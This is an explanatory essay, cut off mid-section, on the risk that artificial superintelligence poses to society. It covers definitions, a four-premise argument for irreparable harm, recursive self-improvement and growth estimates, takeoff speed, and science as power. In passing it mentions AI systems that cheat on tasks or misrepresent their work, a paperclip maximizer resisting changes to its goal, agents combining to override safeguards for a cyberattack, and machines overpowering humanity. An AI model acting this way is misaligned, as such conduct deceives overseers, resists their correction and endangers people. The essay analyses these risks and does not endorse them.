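# Artificial superintelligence as a danger to society: the argument for irreparable harm and the conditions proposed for building it

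## What artificial superintelligence means

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical machine intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design still better ones. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) quotes this passage and adds that the founders of AI research mostly gave no thought to the risk. Many researchers now take seriously a claim that grew out of Good's proviso, that ASI could do irreparable harm to society.

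### Training, agents and alignment

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images and sound) and produce more text. A model turns input into output using a very large set of numbers called parameters. Engineers start with random parameters and let a training program adjust them, rather than writing them by hand. They feed the model an enormous body of text, and at each point the model computes a probability for every word fragment that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. After trillions of fragments, the model writes fluently and reproduces much of what people have written down.

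The next stage is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores each attempt. The training program then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers therefore choose the data and the scoring, but they do not choose how the finished model works internally, and they mostly cannot work it out by examining the model.

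An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. A language model that only answers questions is barely an agent, but it becomes one when developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes a command, such as a web search or a line of code. Other software executes the command and returns the result as text, and the model then picks its next step. According to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), the ability to plan and act makes agents more useful than mere tools, but also more harmful if their goals are wrong or pursuing them has side effects. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) predicted that a general superintelligence would be an agent too, since it could make its own plans, but the usual definitions of ASI do not require it to act on its own initiative.

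Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces the difficulty of this to the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People cannot specify such an objective completely and correctly. Russell's example is the social-media algorithm, which was set to increase clicks and learned to do so by changing what users prefer. With a trained language model, there is also a gap between the score the developers chose and what the model learned to pursue.

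### Human level and beyond

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that roughly matches humans across most or all intellectual tasks. The term dates back to at least 1997, when Mark Gubrud defined it as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints many competing definitions, starting with Gubrud's.

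Researchers still disagree about which humans an AI must match to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the standard at roughly the median person, and defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as having superhuman abilities "across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a higher standard for AGI, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI, using test batteries adapted from those that psychologists use on people.

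A scale of that kind ends where ASI would begin. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) goes somewhat higher. It compares a system with a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties, and the best profile it describes reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. A stronger test would be to equal the sample's top scorer on every faculty. But a system that passed would only match the best people tested, and ASI is supposed to far exceed them. The size of that gap has been described through images more than measured. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, reports Bostrom's suggestion that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is probably smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence.

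### Bostrom's definition and later wordings

Most later writers start from the definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). It defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and it names three fields in particular: social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. In 2003 Bostrom changed "is much smarter than" to "vastly outperforms" and kept the three fields. Both versions leave open what the intellect runs on, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The 1998 text also leaves open whether the intellect is conscious.

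The 2014 book defines superintelligence more briefly, as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". It drops the three fields named in the older definition, one of which was "general wisdom". Bostrom cannot have meant that wisdom includes benevolence, because the 2003 paper itself describes a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make paperclips. But a reader could take it that way and object that a machine wiser than any human would not wreck human society, so the danger is impossible by definition. The book removes the ambiguity by treating wisdom as getting the important things approximately right. It allows that a superintelligent organisation might lack wisdom, neglect some fatal risk and collapse.

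The best-known recent wording comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition for a conditional prohibition. It describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but this description appears in a paragraph of context above the demand, which doesn't define the term itself. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar, requiring only that ASI outperform all humans "at most cognitive tasks". A machine slightly better than everyone at two thirds of such tasks would meet the announcement's definition but not the petition's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is close to Bostrom, with "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

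"All humans" can mean each human individually or all of them working together, and this ambiguity matters more than the choice between "most" and "nearly all". In 1998 and 2003, Bostrom compared superintelligence with individual brains, and he added only that it would "possibly" do research better than all humans combined. But it takes many people to run a country or a vaccine programme. A machine could beat every person at every task and still be weaker than eight billion people with their laboratories and armies, so it takes a separate argument to show that superior intellect would make a machine more powerful than humanity.

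### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. The simplest is speed superintelligence, which can do whatever a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain. Running at ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

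A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom illustrates this with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with present-day technology and a million times Earth's population. If one Newton or Einstein is born for every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

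Quality superintelligence is harder to picture because nobody has encountered an example. It is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom compares it to the gap between people and chimpanzees. Intensive training does not give chimpanzees complex language or long-range planning, and adding more chimpanzees would not either. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above chimpanzees.

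The three forms suit different kinds of work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once finish only a bit sooner than one. Collectives do best when a job, such as building a spacecraft, splits into parts that members can do in parallel and check separately. Bostrom doubts that an office full of hired writers could have produced *In Search of Lost Time*. He also thinks that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. If so, the distinction is more useful for describing how ASI might start than where it would end up.

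The MegaEarth comparison also depends on scientific output growing in proportion to the number of geniuses, which it may not. In the discussion beneath the guide, one participant reported an unpublished count in which significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries first. Whether or not that explains the decline, 700,000 Einsteins would produce much less than 700,000 times the work of one.

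### Hard cases

A chess computer does not meet the definition. Bostrom excluded Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it was smart only within chess and, even there, was not vastly better than the best humans. The second reason does not apply to Google's later program AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi at a superhuman level. AlphaZero is still limited to particular domains, however, and *AI as IA* (2025) classes both machines as what Bostrom calls "domain-specific" superintelligence.

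Corporations and the scientific community are harder to classify, because they do things that no individual could. Bostrom ruled them out in 2003 because they are "not sufficiently integrated" to be intellects and do much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The reading-group guide uses the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as quickly as any human, but the company as a whole adds no thought at that moment. Whatever collective intelligence Target has went into the store's procedures months or years earlier.

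By 2014 Bostrom no longer required a superintelligence to be integrated. His book *Superintelligence* calls firms, countries and even humankind collective intelligences, and it counts the hypothetical MegaEarth as a superintelligence although its inhabitants are only loosely connected. A present-day corporation still does not qualify, because it does not vastly outperform every existing cognitive system across many general domains. Bostrom also excluded corporations in 2003, but for a quite different reason, and the difference matters for teams of AI agents.

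A system that surpasses every living mathematician but is mediocre at nearly everything else would not be ASI under any of the definitions above, because they all require breadth. Such a system is no longer far-fetched, since AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Its mathematical ability would also count for little towards AGI. *A Definition of AGI* averages scores across ten domains, so mathematics contributes at most ten points out of a hundred, even if the system's ability is superhuman.

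*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the averaging also has a flaw in the other direction, because excellence in some domains can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would score 90%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the systems that researchers tested in 2024 and 2025 as "jagged", meaning highly proficient in knowledge-heavy domains but critically deficient in others, notably long-term memory storage. A narrow or jagged system can still be dangerous. For example, a machine that was superhuman only at breaking into computers would be a threat even though it would not be ASI.

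The remaining case, a team of thousands of cooperating AI agents, is the closest to what AI companies expect to build. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who envisions a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in which countless AI models use computers, finish weeks-long tasks without supervision and work with one another. Bostrom's definition allows for this, since it includes an ensemble of networked computers among the possible forms. *From AGI to ASI* states that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel.

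One of Bostrom's reasons for excluding the scientific community, the point about conversation, mostly doesn't apply to the team. A single scientist can talk to a visitor but knows only a small part of what the community knows, whereas a single agent could query the team's shared records during the conversation and answer for the whole team within seconds or minutes. It is less clear whether the team is sufficiently integrated. The reading-group guide lists several relevant advantages of software minds: developers can copy them at will, copies can have the same goals, and at least some kinds could share memories. Human scientists, by contrast, need decades of schooling, compete for jobs and exchange results through journals.

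But agents with a common origin do not necessarily share a purpose. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, which asks when a group of agents counts as one collective agent, warns that competition may lead individually rational AI agents to exhaust a shared resource. A team like that resembles a market more than a single mind. Copies also share blind spots, so if a model judges people badly, a thousand copies of it will too. On balance, Bostrom's 2003 reasons do not exclude a well-coordinated team, though they would exclude a quarrelsome one, and either would still have to pass the test of breadth. However, a team could be dangerous without counting as a superintelligence. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* gives the example of individually harmless agents that combine their abilities to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

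### The objection that intelligence is not a single quantity

All these definitions describe machines as "smarter" than people, which implies that minds can be ranked on a single scale. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* identifies Bostrom's thin treatment of what intelligence is as the biggest problem with his argument. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, goes further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is a complex of many types of cognition. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. His other examples are a squirrel, which remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, as no human can, and a calculator, which is exceptionally good at arithmetic.

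Russell replies that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension, and then even Kelly would have to call it smarter. But he thinks the argument doesn't need a machine that capable, and he compares humans with chimpanzees to show why. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort" to a species that survives only because people allow it. The relevant test is whether one side's combined abilities let it control the other's fate, which is possible even if it is weaker on some dimensions.

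This seems a sound reply to the charge of meaninglessness. It also shows that an AI could be dangerous without surpassing humans in "practically every field." Some researchers do define intelligence as one number. The Legg-Hutter score, which *From AGI to ASI* uses to mark the theoretical limit of superintelligence, adds up how well an agent achieves goals in every computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight. Kelly could fairly respond that the ranking of real minds then depends on the weights. Human testing does not easily resolve this problem. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that psychologists have long had a definition of general intelligence, but that people debating AI have largely not consulted their work.

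Kelly has a second argument, which the chimpanzee example does not address. He writes that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones. Machines as a class outrun, outlift and outcut people, yet after two hundred years of industry no single machine beats an average human at everything physical. This argument could be true, but it is strongest against a single mind with fixed resources. A machine with far more computing power than a brain could lose some performance by being general and still outperform people, and a team of specialist agents could avoid that loss entirely. Such a team can fairly be described as "machines as a class" if its members act together.

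### The argument in four premises

With the terms in place, the case that ASI could do irreparable harm comes down to four premises:

1. People can build ASI.
2. Its intellect would give it more power than humanity has.
3. It might use that power against human survival or freedom.
4. Nobody could undo the harm.

The argument needs all of them, and critics have attacked each one. Kelly challenges the first by asking why humans might not already be near the maximum of intelligence. Russell responds by asking what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Opinion among specialists has shifted. Brundage's review quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio speculating in 2015 that AI might one day hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity. A decade later, Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and Hardin's announcement quotes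 him saying that AI could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within a few years.

The second premise generalises from the human case. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, argues that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not strong muscles or sharp teeth. Kelly objects that thinking alone does not cure cancer, because someone has to run experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

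Because the third premise contains the word "might", it is easier to defend than the confident predictions of doom that sometimes replace it. It does not require the system to be malicious, since a badly chosen objective would be enough, as would an obedient system controlled by someone who wanted to rule.

The fourth premise relies on the second. Extinction is irreparable whatever its cause, but people can ordinarily fight to reverse a loss of freedom. They could not if the machine were stronger than all of them together and, like the paperclip maker Bostrom described in 2003, "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal".

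## Self-improvement as a route to superintelligence

The argument's first premise is that people can build ASI, but they need not do all the work themselves. Once AI is good enough at AI research, it could build better AI, which could then build still better AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. It is the main reason to think ASI might arrive soon after AGI rather than generations later.

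### Good's argument of 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. He thought human survival depended on building the first one early. He also expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a fair description of today's language models.

Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

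That conclusion needs another step, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the step in *The Singularity* by pointing out that people designed the first such machine. If it can design something better than anything people can design, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next generation, provided that each machine is a better designer than its maker.

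But this shows only that each generation improves on the last, and the improvements could shrink. If the first successor is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, no machine in the series will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original, which is too small a gain to count as an intelligence explosion.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilds the argument from three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. The second is that if such AI exists, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, which he calls AI+. The third is that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others.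 He qualifies all three with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to build them.

Chalmers defends the first premise partly by appealing to evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it much faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

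The second premise depends on the method people use to create human-level intelligence. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve the process to produce a generation of geniuses. Brain emulation is similarly limited, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Chalmers expects machine learning, the method behind today's language models, to be extendible, and developers have been extending it for years.

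Only the third premise depends on an intelligence explosion. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold.

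Intelligence may not compound like this. Humans might be near the upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, with each gain in intelligence leading to a smaller one. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle. He replies that even among people, small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results: Alan Turing designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. This is fairly weak support for a claim about every later generation of machines. Turing also worked when many of the field's basic discoveries had yet to be made.

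Chalmers has a good answer to Kelly's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. The argument works with any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. If better programmers can write systems that are better still at programming, then programming ability will explode, whether or not anyone calls it intelligence. Chalmers regards it as unsettled which other abilities would rise with it, though he finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise than the capacity to be happy.

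On balance, David Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a lack of motivation, in which he included deliberate prevention. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the consensus among cadets and staff was that the US government would not try to prevent an explosion, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

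### A simple growth model

Nobody can measure how intelligence translates into design ability, so the proportionality thesis is hard to test directly. Economists who study AI progress use a model with quantities that they can at least estimate. Let C be all the research that anyone has done so far, and let S be the quality of the software, with

S = C^r.

The exponent r is the "returns to research effort". It gives the number of times that S doubles whenever C doubles. Now let the software do the research, so that better software means faster research:

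dC/dt = S.

Each doubling of S requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the software now does the research twice as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

This is why r = 1 is the dividing line between doublings that come faster and doublings that come slower. At r = 1, each doubling needs twice as much research and the software works twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 1.2, each doubling needs only 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes about 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much and takes about 1.35 times as long.

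These small differences add up. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With r = 1.2, the seventh takes six months, and in the model infinitely many doublings occur in a little over nine years. With r = 0.7, progress continues but keeps slowing, and the eighth doubling takes eight years.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail at some point, probably because r falls as software approaches physical limits. It is only useful for asking whether progress would speed up before then. It also shows what is wrong with some early versions of the argument. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, so that everything happens within four years. In the growth model, each doubling takes half as long as the last only in the limit where r is infinite. In other words,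 Yudkowsky's series assumes that improvements never get harder to find. (Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.)

### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research input has grown. Tadepalli (2026) does this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Staff numbers at leading AI laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, while the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, by his pooled estimate. Efficiency has therefore doubled 1.33 times for every 1.24 doublings of research input, which gives an r of about 1.07.

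Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, gave a range without a central estimate. Davidson and Houlden (2025) and Erdil and colleagues (2024) based their estimates on the histories of computer vision and computer chess. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, covered several fields, including language models. The last column of the table below applies the growth model to each central estimate.

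| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1 to 4 | 1.00 to 0.59 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.89 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.72 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.87 |
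| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.96 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill caution that their measures of both research input and output are very imperfect. A reader commenting on Davidson and Houlden's paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, objects that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and that formal presentation could make such guesses look like evidence. This objection seems fair. The estimates do little more than make an explosion hard to rule out.

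Tadepalli objects more fundamentally to using a single r at all. The standard model treats research as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of computing power.

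An explosion then needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more efficiently, but the tasks left to people still limit the pace of research. For example, if people must still do a tenth of the work and nothing can substitute for it, research can go at most ten times faster. (Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly substitute for one another, and under his central assumption the limit would be about 370 times.) If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

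In Tadepalli's calibration, the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both did in 49% of draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore settle more of the dispute than better measurements of anything else in the model.

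### What could slow the loop

The oldest objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that steady progress in fields such as agriculture and drug development has required ever more researchers. AI researchers, too, have already made some of the easy gains, like removing duplicated text from training data. But r already accounts for this because it measures how much improvement each doubling of research produces. The research workforce would also grow, according to Chan and colleagues. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, but they argue that an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years at the current pace of efficiency improvements, once AI does all of the research.

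Kelly's point that thinking cannot replace experiments is a more serious objection, because the simple model leaves experiments out. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power that better software doesn't directly supply. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. In the paper's baseline model it can, and the loop could accelerate. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can barely make up for the shortage, so a larger workforce would mostly be waiting for computing power.

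Which result is right depends on whether small experiments reveal what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs and that more research might improve this, but nobody has shown that it would work well enough. Tadepalli's 49% does not help resolve this, because his model counts only the computing power that runs automated researchers and leaves out what their experiments would use.

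Training time is a related constraint. A frontier model can take three months or more to train, and a faster workforce does not by itself shorten the wait. Developers can partly work around this by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by making training more efficient. Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that new internet text will not keep up with even today's pace of progress after 2028. For mathematics and coding, developers have turned to reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts supply the training data. This approach suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change some code and see whether the result runs better. It suits biology less, because the feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. The self-improvement loop could therefore run quickly in software and still leave AI much weaker in some other fields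 that the definition of ASI covers.

Tasks that AI cannot do could slow self-improvement. Davidson and colleagues (2026), whose model includes both software and hardware research, found that fast enough automation could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would hold up the rest.

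### How much AI research AI does now

AI already does part of the work of building AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 page on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, which reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Google says it uses AI, to differing degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically every part of the company.

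But code is only part of research, and a person may have decided what the code should do. A later Anthropic report, by Favaro and Wright, comes closer to measuring how much of the research AI does. It divides the company's research and development on models into 378 categories of task, weights each by the staff time spent on it, and rates how far AI has automated it. AI did 1% of the work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Even if the ratings were somewhat generous, this is a very large change for five months. But Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks make up the 26%, or whether the remaining 74% includes tasks that would hold up the rest.

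Independent measurements also show rapid progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. Tadepalli reports that the longest time horizon among frontier models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onwards. In 2023 the best systems could complete only research tasks that take people seconds. Now they complete tasks that take experts hours to days. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

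Tadepalli uses the time horizon to estimate how fast AI is taking over research. By his figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it, but some research tasks are hard for reasons other than length. An experienced scientist might take ten minutes to decide which question to work on, and a model that can complete week-long programming projects could still choose badly. If so, Tadepalli's method overstates how much of the work AI can take over.

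The evidence on research judgement is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems beat human experts at producing solutions to an AI safety problem, at predicting in some situations which research ideas would succeed, and at choosing worthwhile next steps. One automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a system is in practice.

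Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. The group includes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work well and also have an interest in how it looks. The claim about newer systems is less safe than the claim that the level has not yet been reached, because nobody outside the companies has the data to judge how close those systems are.

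### Hard and soft takeoff

Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it hard if it is too fast for people to intervene and soft if it is slow enough. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow case in which some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches the level of an average person. That leaves time to test the programs repeatedly and to build institutions that promote cooperation.

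An r above 1 does not guarantee a hard takeoff, because the speed also depends on how long the first doubling takes. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, the first six doublings take about four and a half years, which is long enough to pass laws. If the first doubling takes a month, all six take under five months. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect a fast start. If AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands of people.

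They estimate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Whether this counts as a hard takeoff depends on who has to intervene. A company could stop its own computers in that time, but a parliament or an international conference would struggle to agree before the systems under discussion were obsolete.

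It is also unclear how many doublings separate AGI from ASI. In the growth model, S measures software quality, and a program that does the same work with half the computing power counts as a doubling even though it is no smarter. An explosion in software might therefore produce a vast number of human-level researchers before producing anything far beyond human level. Those researchers would be the kind of collective that Bostrom's definition allows if they worked together well and were good at more than AI research.

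The first premise does not depend on an intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, software's improvement of itself would slow down, but people would go on building computers and hiring researchers, and ASI could still arrive that way, though later and with more warning. By one estimate that Tadepalli uses, better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and growth in computing power accounts for the rest.

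## Scientific creativity as a source of power

The argument's second premise is that ASI's intellect would give it more power than humanity has. Science is the most obvious way for intellect to produce power, since people owe most of their power over nature to scientific discoveries. A machine that was a far better scientist than anyone alive might gain similar power over people.

### Bostrom's list of technologies

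In 2003 Bostrom took up Good's idea that superintelligence may be the last invention people ever need to make. It would do research better than any person, so progress would speed up in every other field. Extra researchers would be cheap, because a copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing beyond the hardware that runs it. He concluded that the first superintelligence would probably quickly develop every technology people can now foresee, and others that nobody has thought of.

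His examples start from mature molecular manufacturing, a still hypothetical method of building objects molecule by molecule. He thought its applications would include:

- very powerful computers
- weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power"
- space travel, including probes that build copies of themselves
- an end to ageing and disease
- fine control of human moods, emotions and motives
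- uploading, another name for brain emulation
- the revival of people in cryonic storage
- fully realistic virtual reality

The weapons matter most for the second premise. "Safely" presumably means without suffering a nuclear strike in return. A nuclear-armed country can deter any attacker it can hurt, so armies would pose little danger to a machine able to remove the threat of retaliation.

Bostrom described his paper as a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas, and it does go from better research to finished technology in a single step, without explaining who would run the experiments or build the first molecular factory.

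### Nielsen on cheap destruction

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that deep understanding is always "dual use", meaning that people can apply it to help or to harm. His argument applies even if ASI is purely a tool. Relativity and quantum mechanics were crucial to much of modern medicine, materials and computing, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen doesn't think this was an accident, because understanding what the universe is made of gives people control over it in a very general way, and nobody can learn only the pleasant consequences.

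Nuclear weapons take a lot of capital and scarce fissile material, which makes it plausible to limit their spread. But those barriers are a lucky fact about physics, and the next discovery might not have similar ones. Nielsen asks whether there could be an easily followed recipe for ending humanity that people have so far been too ignorant to find. He argues that nobody can be confident there isn't one, and that ASI could find it, though he doesn't claim that one exists.

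It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Several centuries of science have not turned up such a recipe, but humans did that searching, and ASI would search much further. The same understanding would help people build defences. Nielsen grants that societies have been very good at developing safeguards for new technologies, and that many disasters he feared when he was young, such as runaway population growth, never came. He doubts that safeguards would keep up this time, because ASI could create many threats at once, produce them faster, and put them within reach of small groups.

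Nielsen's argument also supports a somewhat different conclusion from Bostrom's. The weapons Bostrom describes would put one machine, or its owner, ahead of everyone else. A cheap recipe would let its holder destroy but not rule, and anyone who had it would put everyone at risk. That is enough for irreparable harm, but it does not show that the machine itself would be more powerful than humanity.

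Both arguments start with an idea and end with its effects in the world. Getting from one to the other requires a discovery, experiments to show that it works, manufacturing, and finally use against people who may resist.

### Discovery

Discovery in pure mathematics needs almost nothing but intellect and computing power, and AI made enormous progress there in 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution to one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, treating them as continuous rather than as collections of molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time under these equations. The proof shows that it can, at least when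 a smooth outside force acts on it. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out while its total energy stays finite.

About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company's researchers had assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to this one, showed them that solution, and used software to share the most useful ideas between groups.

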